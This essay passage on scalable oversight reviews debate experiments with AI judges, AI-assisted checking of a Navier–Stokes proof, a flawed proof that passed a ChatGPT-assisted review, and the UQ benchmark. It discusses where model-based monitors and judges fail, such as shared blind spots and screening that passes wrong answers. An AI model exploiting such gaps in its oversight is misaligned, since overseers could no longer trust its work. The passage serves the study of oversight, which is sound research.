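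In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

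These are large improvements, but the judges lacked only the text, and a debater can fill that gap by quoting the relevant passage. Someone who can't follow a 166-page proof has the whole text but lacks the ability to understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared several kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped when the judge was missing information, but on other tasks, including mathematics, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. The success with stories may therefore not carry over to open problems.

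The Navier–Stokes dispute is a more recent case of assisted review. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mismatch in a particular lemma and asked it to find any discrepancies. In under four minutes, it reported that the paper used four derivatives and the Lean code used five, and it cited the relevant lines. This was useful because the researchers could check those lines themselves instead of trusting the model's opinion. But they had told it where to look. A fair test would include lemmas without a mismatch and count how often the model reported one anyway.

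A model used as a reviewer can also make the same mistake as the model it is checking. OpenAI's incorrect First Proof submission passed a review that included checks by ChatGPT, and the company changed its assessment only because of outside experts. Two models from the same developer may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent referees.

*UQ: Assessing Language Models on Unsolved Questions* (2025) presents a benchmark of 500 questions that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had left unanswered. When a model proposes an answer, other models screen it for errors, and people then check the answers that pass. When the benchmark was released, the best model's answers passed the screening on only 15% of the questions, and early human checks confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

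An answer can pass the screening and still be wrong, so that 15% isn't an accuracy score. Some of the questions are probably very hard, while others may have gone unanswered because few people saw them or cared. An evaluator would need to know how many capable people had tried a question before calling an answer to it superhuman, as with the obscure Erdős problems that AI solved before Bloom made his selection.
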